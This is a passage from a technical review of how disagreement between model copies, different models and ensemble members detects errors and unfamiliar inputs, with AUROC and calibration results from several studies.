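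The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on the test half. In the combined scores, "confidence" means the 8-bit copy's entropy, its highest probability and the margin between its top two options.

| Score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| 6-bit copy's doubt about the answer | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence and the 6-bit copy combined | 0.691 | 0.770 |
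| 8-bit copy's doubt after reordering the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Confidence and reordering combined | 0.742 | 0.815 |
| All combined | 0.743 | 0.817 |

On its own, disagreement with the 6-bit copy detected errors no better than entropy, which needs no second copy. For the smaller model, the difference in AUROC was 0.001 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.011). Combining disagreement with confidence raised AUROC by 0.009 over entropy for the smaller model (interval 0.002 to 0.015) and by 0.003 for the larger one, where the interval included zero. When Khan and T used five-fold cross-validation on all the questions, the combination raised AUROC by 0.008 and 0.004 over confidence. Both gains were distinguishable from zero, so disagreement added information, though only a little.

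The two models also gained on different benchmarks. The smaller model gained 0.020 on ARC-Easy and 0.024 on ARC-Challenge, with no clear gain on MMLU or HellaSwag. The larger one gained 0.018 on HellaSwag and nothing on the other three. A developer could not have used one model's results to predict which benchmarks a second copy would help the other model on.

Like Gorbett and Jana's score, the best score reflects both disagreement and the second copy's own doubt. Scores that depend only on the difference between the copies did worse. For the smaller model, the AUROC over all the questions was 0.553 for whether the answer changed, 0.584 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 0.688 for the 6-bit copy's doubt. For the larger model, the figures were 0.572, 0.755 and 0.767.

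### Why the second copy added so little

The 6-bit copy's doubt score had a rank correlation of 0.832 with the 8-bit copy's entropy, so they ranked the questions similarly. Slightly rounding the weights leaves most of the model's knowledge and mistakes unchanged.

Khan and T tested whether the small gain was real by shuffling the disagreement scores among questions from the same task with similar entropy. Shuffling kept any link between disagreement and the task or the model's confidence, but broke its link to the individual question. The gain fell from 0.0082 to an average of −0.0005 over 20 shuffles, which shows that the second copy's reading of each question contained some information of its own.

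They also tested whether rounding itself mattered by adding random noise to the smaller model's weights, with the same average squared error as rounding to 4 bits. The rounded copy's doubt had an AUROC of 0.550. Three noisy copies ranged from 0.531 to 0.649, averaging 0.597. Two more, with noise matched separately to small groups of weights, had 0.468 and 0.553. The noisy copies changed between 45% and 68% of the answers, so matching the size of the error did not match its effect on the answers. The experiment gives no evidence that rounding works better than other small disturbances of the weights.

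The amount of damage to a copy affected how well its doubt score predicted errors much more than the type of damage did. Across 14 rounded and noisy copies, the more answers a copy changed, the worse its score predicted errors (rank correlation −0.895). The 6-bit copy changed 15.8% of the answers. The main 3-bit copy changed 74.3% and was right only 24.6% of the time, about the rate of guessing.

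With a copy that damaged, the relationship can reverse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the 3-bit copy had an AUROC of 0.410, so right answers tended to have higher disagreement than wrong ones. This is because the damaged copy disagrees most with confident answers, which are more often right. For example, if the damaged copy gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 and the first branch gives its answer 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the divergence is 0.46 bits. If the first branch instead gives its answer 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the divergence is 0.02 bits. A developer who lowered confidence in proportion to this score would tend to lower it more for right answers than for wrong ones.

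Adding more damaged copies didn't solve the problem. The share of the four 4-bit copies that disagreed with the answer had an AUROC of 0.574, and the disagreement term from the entropy split scored 0.500, no better than chance.

### Reordering the answer options

Asking the same 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked much better. Khan and T moved each option one place along, so that the text labelled A became B and the last option became A. They then measured the probability the copy gave to its original answer under the new letter. Doubt measured this way had an AUROC 0.049 higher than that of entropy for the smaller model and 0.042 higher for the larger one.

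This score had a rank correlation of only 0.472 with entropy. Language models often favour an option because of its letter or position, and a rounded copy that reads the same prompt is likely to have the same preference. Reordering the options exposes that preference. Averaging the smaller model's probabilities over four orders also raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 55.4%, which suggests that position had caused many of its errors.

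The difference is clearest among confident answers. In the one-third of questions where the smaller model had the lowest entropy, 29.5% of its answers were wrong. The AUROC for detecting these errors was 0.673 for entropy, 0.658 for the 6-bit copy's doubt, and 0.755 for the doubt after reordering.

Individual questions from this group show how the scores differ. The table gives the probability of the 8-bit copy's original answer in each reading.

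| Question | Original answer | 8-bit copy | 6-bit copy | Options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main influence on foreign policy, according to systemic theories | wrong | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| A characteristic of a developed country | wrong | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| What happens to water vapour in rising air | right | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The 6-bit copy caught the first error but missed the second, and it raised a false alarm on the third question. Reordering was more useful in the last two cases. It also caused false alarms on other questions, including one about a boy pouring milk over cereal, where the probability of a right answer fell from 0.83 to 0.30.

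These results cover only multiple-choice questions and two small models from one family. The rounding was a simple simulation, and common compression methods do less damage at the same number of bits. Khan and T did not test a copy between 6 and 8 bits, so a less damaged copy might do better. But the 8-bit reference already differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of answers, so some of its disagreement with a closer copy would come from its own rounding.

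### Calibration in the two-precision study

Khan and T also used the first half of the questions to recalibrate confidence by fitting a logistic regression, which weights each score and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The Brier score in this table counts one squared error per answer, so a constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Confidence based on | 0.6B: ECE | 0.6B: Brier | 1.7B: ECE | 1.7B: Brier |
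|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, not recalibrated | 18.1% | 0.260 | 21.2% | 0.235 |
| Entropy | 3.2% | 0.222 | 7.3% | 0.186 |
| Three confidence measures | 1.4% | 0.221 | 2.1% | 0.178 |
| Confidence and 6-bit copy | 2.0% | 0.220 | 1.8% | 0.176 |
| Confidence and reordering | 2.5% | 0.204 | 2.2% | 0.160 |

Recalibrating the 8-bit copy's own confidence cut its expected calibration error (ECE) by about 90%. Adding the 6-bit copy did not clearly improve on this, since the 95% intervals overlap. Reordering left ECE about the same but improved the Brier score, because it better separated right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

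The better ranking would help a system that withholds doubtful answers. If the smaller model answers only the half of the questions ranked safest, its accuracy is 62.3% using entropy, 63.0% using the 6-bit copy and 66.2% using reordering.

If a larger model is available, reordering may not be worth the extra weight reads, even when it ranks errors better than entropy does. Passing 20% of questions from the smaller model to the larger one gave an accuracy of 56.7% when the questions were selected by reordering, compared with 53.9% when they were selected by entropy. But with the same total weight reads, selecting by entropy alone could pass on 51% of the questions, for an accuracy of 61.3%.

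### Disagreement between models from different companies

A model from another company may make different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana argue that such an outside check is needed because a model's own probabilities can show how confident it is, but not whether that confidence is warranted.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues tested this with five language models of 7–9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks covered question answering, mathematics, translation and summarising, and the models wrote out their answers instead of choosing from options. The paper, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

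The usual check on such answers is self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore calculate three quantities from the similarity in meaning between answers, on a scale where 1 means identical:

- Self-inconsistency is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
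- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those from the whole group of models.
- Cross-model disagreement is total uncertainty minus self-inconsistency.

A model that always gives the same answer has a self-inconsistency of 0. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.6 to the group's answers, its cross-model disagreement and total uncertainty are both 0.4.

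To keep the comparison fair, both cases used ten answers, either ten from one model or two from each of the five. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Self-inconsistency | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| WMT16, German to English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
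| XSum, summaries of news articles | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open, questions from web searches | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA, questions that include ambiguous ones | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| QASPER, questions about scientific papers | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746 with all tasks pooled, a much larger gain than Khan and T. got from the second precision. Cross-model disagreement was most useful where self-consistency failed to detect errors. Among the 5% most self-consistent answers, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. The difference shrank as self-consistency fell.

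The size of the gains on individual tasks is uncertain because the researchers used only 100 questions per task. On CoQA and the translation task, the models were right 91–97% of the time, so each AUROC depends on only three to nine wrong answers. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model gave 29–42 wrong answers.

Asking one model more times was less effective than asking several models once each. On TriviaQA, increasing the number of answers from 5 to 20 raised the average AUROC of self-inconsistency from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. Total uncertainty scored higher in this experiment than in the main comparison on the same task, even with the same ten answers (0.87 against 0.82). The size of the advantage is therefore in doubt, but its direction was the same for every model.

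Hamidieh and colleagues also replaced the other companies' models with noisy copies of the first model. The copies sometimes helped, but less overall than the separate models did, which is consistent with Khan and T's results. With Mistral as the first model, adding one other model beat self-consistency on every task, and the largest further gain usually came from adding a third.

Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Comparing models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those baselines are close to 0.5, the AUROC for guessing, so they left more room for improvement than the entropy baseline in Khan and T, which already had an AUROC of 0.68 or more.

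### When disagreement is misleading

Cross-model disagreement was often a weak signal on its own. Its average AUROC was 0.52 on AmbigQA and 0.53 on NQ-open, compared with 0.72 and 0.68 for self-inconsistency. On these two datasets, cross-model disagreement helped only when combined with another signal.

Disagreement also did worse at finding errors on tasks where different models succeeded on different questions. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how much accuracy would rise if the right model were always picked, and found a correlation of −0.72 between that figure and the AUROC of disagreement. When only the first model answers correctly, the others give different answers, which makes the correct one look doubtful. Disagreement works best when the models are right on the same questions and make different mistakes on the rest.

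This problem especially affects a strong first model. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and including the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. On XSum, an article can also have many good summaries, so two different answers may both be acceptable.

A higher rate of disagreement does not show that the second branch is better. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared a team of five copies of one Qwen model, each told to reason in a different style, with a team that also included Llama models. On TruthfulQA, the mixed team disagreed on fewer questions (49.2% against 54.3%), but its vote count had a higher AUROC (0.881 against 0.798). On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the mixed team again disagreed less (45.6% against 53.0%) and had a higher AUROC (0.675 against 0.647).

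Vote counts can't rank unanimous answers, because they give them all the same score. For the single-model team on StrategyQA, a method that also used the answers' wording and stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on unanimous answers.

### Errors that all the branches share

Disagreement between models cannot detect errors that they all share. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured these shared errors by having six language models imitate survey respondents from 12 countries on 60 questions and comparing their answers with those of real respondents. Errors shared by all six models accounted for 58% of the variance in the models' errors.

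Suppose 40% of people in one country agree with a statement, but three models estimate 58%, 60% and 62%. Their average is 20 points too high, although they barely disagree. In a second country the true figure is 30%, and the models estimate 48%, 50% and 52%. Each model overestimates by the same amount in both countries (18, 20 or 22 points), so it gets the 10-point difference between them exactly right.

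Zerhoudi found that, in the survey data, disagreement was better at identifying invalid estimates of differences between countries (AUROC 0.87) than invalid estimates for a single country (AUROC 0.71). An estimate counted as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 points off. About 65% of the shared error was constant across countries, so it cancelled out when countries were compared.

An experiment supports this explanation. Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven countries to estimate the error the models shared on each question, then subtracted it from their estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Disagreement didn't change, because subtracting the same number from every model's estimate leaves the differences between them the same. Comparing the models with each other could not have provided the correction.

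Disagreement between models still found errors that variation in a single model's answers missed. For five of the six models, the spread of a model's repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.51–0.58 for its errors in comparing countries, while disagreement between models had 0.75–0.80. But low disagreement did not guarantee a valid comparison. Of the comparisons with a clear verdict, 63.7% were invalid. After Zerhoudi removed the fifth with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the rest were still invalid.

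Image classifiers share mistakes too, even when their designs differ. *Consensus vs. Controversy* (Lee, 2026) compared 12 pretrained convolutional networks, transformers and multilayer perceptrons on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. All 12 models were right on 56.4% of the images, and all 12 were wrong on 7.3%.

For 4.54% of the images in *Consensus vs. Controversy*, at least ten of the 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the official label, with an average confidence of 0.6 or more. The paper treats these images as possible labelling mistakes. Some show several objects or belong to classes that look alike, so the models may be right and the label wrong. The figure therefore overstates the rate of shared, confident errors by an unknown amount.

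Disagreement still helped to show where confidence was too high. The models' confidence closely matched their accuracy on the fifth of images with the least disagreement, which Lee called consensus images, but was systematically too high on the fifth with the most, which Lee called controversial, especially above 0.8. A correction that treats both groups alike would leave this difference in calibration, which disagreement could help to remove.

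### How often language models give the same wrong answer

When two language models both answer a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this for 71 models on questions with three wrong options, where random choices among those options would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size tended to match more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so a more accurate second model may not make more independent errors.

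Models from competing companies can also share confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions from GPQA. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than expected from their preferences for particular option positions. The result was statistically significant for two of the three Claude models. Average confidence in the shared wrong answers was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong. The sample is small and exploratory, but a second branch would need to expose confident errors of this kind.

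Shared errors also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

These percentages can overstate how many errors disagreement will miss, because they leave out questions where only one model was wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 30 wrong. Both are wrong on 18, and they give the same wrong answer on 15 of those. Their answers match on 83% of the questions both got wrong (15 of 18), but disagreement misses only half of the first model's errors (15 of 30).

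*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of matching wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which here gives 15/42, or 36%. To decide how much to trust agreement, a developer instead needs the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats.

### What agreement can show

In the example with 100 questions, both models are right on 58 and give the same wrong answer on 15. When they agree, the answer is right 79% of the time (58 of 73), compared with 70% for the first model overall. When they disagree, the first model is right on 12 of 27 questions, or 44%.

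Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the second model repeats the first model's right answers much more often than its wrong ones. Throughout the table, the first model is right 70% of the time and the second repeats 83% of those right answers. Only the share of wrong answers it repeats varies.

| Wrong answers repeated | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy when they disagree |
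|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 31% |
| 50% | 79% | 44% |
| 83% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 68% | 80% |

At 83%, agreement carries no information, because the second model is as likely to repeat a wrong answer as a right one. Above 83%, agreement is evidence that the answer is wrong. This could happen on questions built around a popular misconception, if both models have learned it and only the first sometimes avoids it.

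Agreement between two models can raise the probability that an answer is right, but only labelled examples can show by how much. Those examples have to resemble the inputs the model will receive, because the share of errors that both models make can change with the subject. When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, so it can justify lowering confidence or asking a person to check, but not automatically adopting the second model's answer.

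## Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

For unfamiliar inputs, a developer usually has no labelled examples to show how much to trust agreement. Disagreement looks most promising here, partly because it needs no labels. Also, training pushes two branches towards the same answers on inputs like the training examples, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. For example, two networks trained on photographs of cats and dogs don't have to learn anything about lorries, so their answers to a photograph of a lorry should depend on accidents such as their random starting weights.

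Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs was part of the early case for deep ensembles. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained networks on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. Combining the networks improved the predictions, especially far from those points.

### New classes and changed conditions

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for two situations that call for different responses. If a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs is given a photograph of a lorry, any answer is wrong, so its confidence should be as low as possible. A blurred photograph of a cat still belongs to a familiar class, and the classifier may label it correctly, so its confidence should fall only as much as its accuracy does.

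Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested models under changed conditions by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably on strong ones. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on distorted images and the lowest ECE on strongly distorted ones, though five networks gave most of the benefit.

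The results for new classes were less favourable to ensembles. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, although ensembles also produced high values. High entropy doesn't prove that a method can recognise new classes, because temperature scaling can raise entropy on familiar images too. In a smaller test, most methods gave confident answers when networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on images from another dataset, Not-MNIST.

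Ovadia and colleagues measured the pooled prediction, which reflects both each branch's own uncertainty and the disagreement between branches, so the results don't show which of the two made the ensembles better.

### Comparing inputs with equal uncertainty

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues separated the two. They used ensembles of five networks, with ten network designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The shifted images all belonged to familiar classes. Some had artificial distortions, and others came from new collections such as CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

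As expected, the variance between the networks was higher on shifted images. But each network's own uncertainty was also higher on those images, and variance tends to change with it. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the networks had the same average uncertainty, the difference in variance almost disappeared.

Average variance can be higher on shifted images only because more of them are hard. Suppose easy images have a variance of 0.01 and hard ones 0.06, whether they are familiar or shifted. If 20% of familiar images and 50% of shifted images are hard, the average variance is 0.020 on the familiar set and 0.035, or 75% higher, on the shifted set. Yet once a developer knows whether an image is easy or hard, its variance doesn't help them tell which set it came from.

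In the paper's two main examples, variance at equal uncertainty differed by about 1% between familiar and shifted images. Abe and colleagues also shuffled the two groups 100 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In most of their comparisons, the real difference was a few per cent, statistically insignificant, or both. Some networks showed larger increases on heavily distorted images, but not consistently across networks or distortions.

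Disagreement does increase on unfamiliar inputs for some models. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model that represents every curve compatible with its data, to 25 points between 0 and 5. The possible curves varied much more between −5 and 0, where there was no data, even at the same level of noise. The problem is therefore using a few trained networks as a substitute for all the models that fit the data.

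### Replacing the ensemble with a larger network

Variance equals the gain in Brier score from averaging the branches, so Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network would do better on the same images. They compared the average of four ResNet-18 networks with a single network four times as wide. The average and the wide network had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected in the same way.

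The ensemble's improvement over a single ResNet-18 on each image correlated with the larger network's improvement, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same small network. But they were about as similar as the improvements of two ensembles of equal quality. On this evidence, networks disagree mainly where a larger network would do better.

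Abe and colleagues also collected results from 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. A single network's accuracy on familiar images closely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones, and almost the same relationship held for ensembles. Averaging improved accuracy on shifted images, but by no more than its improvement on familiar images would suggest, even when the ensemble mixed different network designs.

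These results seem to conflict with those of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement on moderately or strongly distorted images. One difference is that Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar images, and widening a network doesn't guarantee that it will match an ensemble on those images. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can be hard to train. Averaging several smaller networks remains a practical alternative for developers who can't train one.

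### New classes among ImageNet photographs

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including other ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise.

Their disagreement score was mutual information, which for an ensemble is the same as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its members. They compared it with entropy and with the energy score, which is calculated from a network's logits:

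energy = −log Σ exp(logit)

Unlike softmax probabilities, energy depends on the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but their energies are −2.4 and −12.4. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

In the table, AUROC measures how well each score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The false-positive rate is the share of one group that a detector misclassifies when it correctly classifies 95% of the other group.

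| Score | AUROC, average of nine sets | False-positive rate, average | False-positive rate, iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Average entropy of five networks | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Entropy of the pooled prediction | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Energy of one network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% |
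| Average energy of five networks | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% |

Disagreement among five networks detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the entropy of one network, with a false-positive rate 30–40 percentage points higher on some sets. The pooled entropy of all five did slightly worse on average than the energy of one network, so the choice of score can matter more than the number of branches. But energy did worse than entropy on the ImageNet classes most similar to the familiar ones, where a single network had an AUROC of 0.760 with energy and 0.782 with entropy.

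Mutual information did badly because branches that are all unsure give similar probabilities, so they disagree little. Suppose two branches of a cat-or-dog classifier see a lorry, and each gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Both branches are as uncertain as possible, but their divergence is zero. If they then see a familiar cat, and one gives "cat" 0.9 while the other gives it 0.6, the divergence is 0.09 bits. A disagreement score therefore ranks the cat as less familiar than the lorry.

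Mutual information gave the best results on one set, ImageNet-O, whose creators chose unfamiliar images that a trained ResNet classified with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the five networks were also individually more confident on these images, so their predictions could disagree more. This exception matters because moderation is meant to catch confident mistakes. But ImageNet-O's creators deliberately selected such mistakes, so the set doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

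### Why averaging still helps

The average entropy of five networks detected unfamiliar images better than the entropy of one, even though the average does not measure how much the networks disagree. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a separate detector. The detectors make different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels out some of the mistakes.

Suppose one network has an entropy of 0.2 on an unfamiliar image and 0.6 on a familiar one, so it is wrongly more confident on the unfamiliar image. A second network has entropies of 1.4 and 0.4. The averages are 0.8 and 0.5, so the entropy is now correctly higher for the unfamiliar image. The same reasoning applies to energy, and averaging raised its AUROC from 0.886 to 0.902.

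On this account, the useful signal is the branches' average uncertainty rather than the distance between their predictions, though the branches still need to differ because identical ones would make identical mistakes. Lowering confidence further when the branches disagree would need separate evidence. Xia and Bouganis found that, at a given average entropy, mutual information (a measure of disagreement) was similar on familiar and unfamiliar images, though slightly higher on textures.

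### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons give conflicting results on how well ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, also used ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble detected unfamiliar images clearly better than the single-network baseline, whether those images were similar to the familiar ones or very different. This suggests that Xia and Bouganis's result does not hold in every ImageNet test.

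*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a less favourable result. In one comparison, deep ensembles ranked 11th at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.81, but first at active learning, which means choosing the most useful examples to label next. A disagreement score can therefore be good at finding gaps that more training data would fill but mediocre at recognising inputs from another source.

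The choice of disagreement score also affects the result. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three scores, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and found mutual information the most reliable. A score based only on the branches' top answers was weaker because it is zero whenever those answers match. According to the paper, the ranking can depend on the kind of shift and the test procedure. This may also be why *probly* reached a different conclusion from Xia and Bouganis.

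*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that, in nearly all models, disagreement between the branches was much smaller than their average uncertainty. A plain ensemble still performed well overall, which fits Xia and Bouganis's account that averaging can help even when the disagreement term is small.

Single-network methods have also become more competitive with deep ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, but they place some single-network methods in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods test familiarity directly by measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

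*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity to measure. As training data grow, fewer models fit them, so disagreement shrinks. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, only one model might remain. There would then be no epistemic uncertainty about a lorry, even though lorries would be just as unfamiliar. The argument is strongest for models with few adjustable weights. For a very flexible network, even unlimited photographs of cats and dogs may not determine its answer for a lorry.

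### Less disagreement in wider networks

A theoretical result helps explain why disagreement tracks the benefit of a larger network. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks that predict numbers. Their hidden units compute fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts only the last layer. Each network has more features than training examples, so it can fit every example exactly.

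Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such networks is identical to one infinitely wide network. The variance between networks therefore equals

E[(prediction of one network − prediction of the infinitely wide network)²]

where E is the average over random features. In this model, branches disagree about an input to the extent that widening the network would change its prediction. That is not the same as asking whether the training data settle the answer.

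The two coincide if the features follow a normal distribution. In that case,

variance at x = C × r(x)² / (D − N − 1)

where D is the number of features, N is the number of training examples and C is the same for every input. The term r(x)² is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which is high where the training data say little about x. But in an experiment with ReLU units, a common type of hidden unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, the variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

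Even in the favourable case, disagreement depends on the network's width. With six training examples, increasing the features from 200 to 2,000 changes the denominator from 193 to 1,993 and cuts the variance by about 90%, even though the data are the same. Every input's variance falls by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same, but a rule that subtracts a fixed amount of confidence per unit of variance now subtracts much less. A developer would have to refit the weight on disagreement, as JUCAL does with its constant c₂, whenever the width changed.

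Dern and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in ordinary neural networks trained to predict house prices. Their proofs don't cover classifiers, or networks whose features change during training.

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged each group. As the groups grew, their averages became more alike, because differences between individual networks partly cancel out within a group. Mutual information between groups therefore fell, even on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, and detection of unfamiliar inputs got slightly worse. If the networks vary independently around a common average, the expected squared difference between the averages of two groups of 12 is one twelfth of that between two single networks.

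Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself act like an ensemble, since it averages over many internal units. To test whether disagreement shrinks with width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, varying the width between ensembles. The ensembles of wider networks had similar accuracy, but their members disagreed less, as measured by mutual information, on both digits and unfamiliar images. Yet the AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly. Kirsch also cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath that found considerably worse detection in wider networks trained on CIFAR-10. Lower disagreement therefore doesn't always make it harder to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but it does change what a given disagreement score means.

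Kirsch also tried to recover disagreement from single pretrained image models, which normally average information from different regions of an image before classifying it. Removing that step gave a separate prediction for each region, so the ResNet models had up to 49 branches. The test images came from ImageNet-v2, so their classes were familiar.

Without recalibration, withholding the images with the most disagreement gave better accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the rest than withholding those with the highest entropy in the original model. Temperature scaling helped the original model most, and after scaling, disagreement gave better accuracy and NLL only among the least uncertain images. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising.

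### Training two heads to disagree

If ordinary training doesn't produce useful disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, a developer can train for it. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, did this with two heads on a shared trunk. They used labelled images of familiar classes and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. Their method has four steps:

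1. Train the trunk and both heads on the labelled images.
2. Continue this training on a small batch of labelled images.
3. Train on another labelled batch together with an unlabelled batch, and add a penalty if the heads don't differ enough on the unlabelled images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten passes through the data.

The penalty in step 3 is

max(1.2 − average of [H(p₁) − H(p₂)], 0)

where H(p₁) and H(p₂) are the entropies of the two heads' predictions. It pushes the first head towards equal probabilities for all classes and the second towards certainty. The labelled images keep both heads accurate on familiar classes, so it is easier for the network to separate them on unfamiliar ones.

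The detector classifies a new image as familiar or unfamiliar by adding up the absolute differences between the heads' probabilities and comparing the total with a threshold. Identical predictions give a total of zero. With 100 classes, if one head assigns 0.01 to every class and the other assigns 1 to a single class, the total is 0.99 for that class plus 99 × 0.01 for the others, or 1.98. Yu and Aizawa found that a threshold of 1 worked well.

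Yu and Aizawa's detector had an AUROC of 0.996 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and shrunken TinyImageNet images as the unfamiliar one, compared with 0.716 for a single network's confidence and 0.962 for a specially trained ensemble of five networks. But the detector had already been trained on most of the test images, without their labels, and Yu and Aizawa also tuned it using 1,000 images known to be familiar or unfamiliar.

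The method still worked when the unfamiliar images in training and testing came from different collections. The detection error was 0.5–0.7% with one collection of cropped images for training and another for testing, compared with 0.2% when both collections were used in both stages.

The mixture of unlabelled images mattered more:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images in the unlabelled set | Detection error | Average entropy gap, familiar | Average entropy gap, unfamiliar |
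|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 9,000 | 0.7% | 0.05 | 3.08 |
| 9,000 and 2,000 | 0.3% | 0.62 | 4.03 |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.05 | 3.93 |
| 9,000 and 500 | 3.8% | 1.08 | 3.40 |

The heads began to disagree on familiar images because of the penalty. With 100 classes, the entropy gap cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.61, so if 500 of 9,500 images are unfamiliar, they can add at most 0.24 to the average gap. To raise that average to 1.2, training has to make the heads disagree on familiar images as well. The detector could still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones fairly well, but a rule that lowered confidence in proportion to the gap would also lower it on familiar images.

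Fine-tuning also lowered classification accuracy by 5%. Yu and Aizawa suggest keeping the original classifier for the answers and using the two heads only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Confining disagreement to new classes

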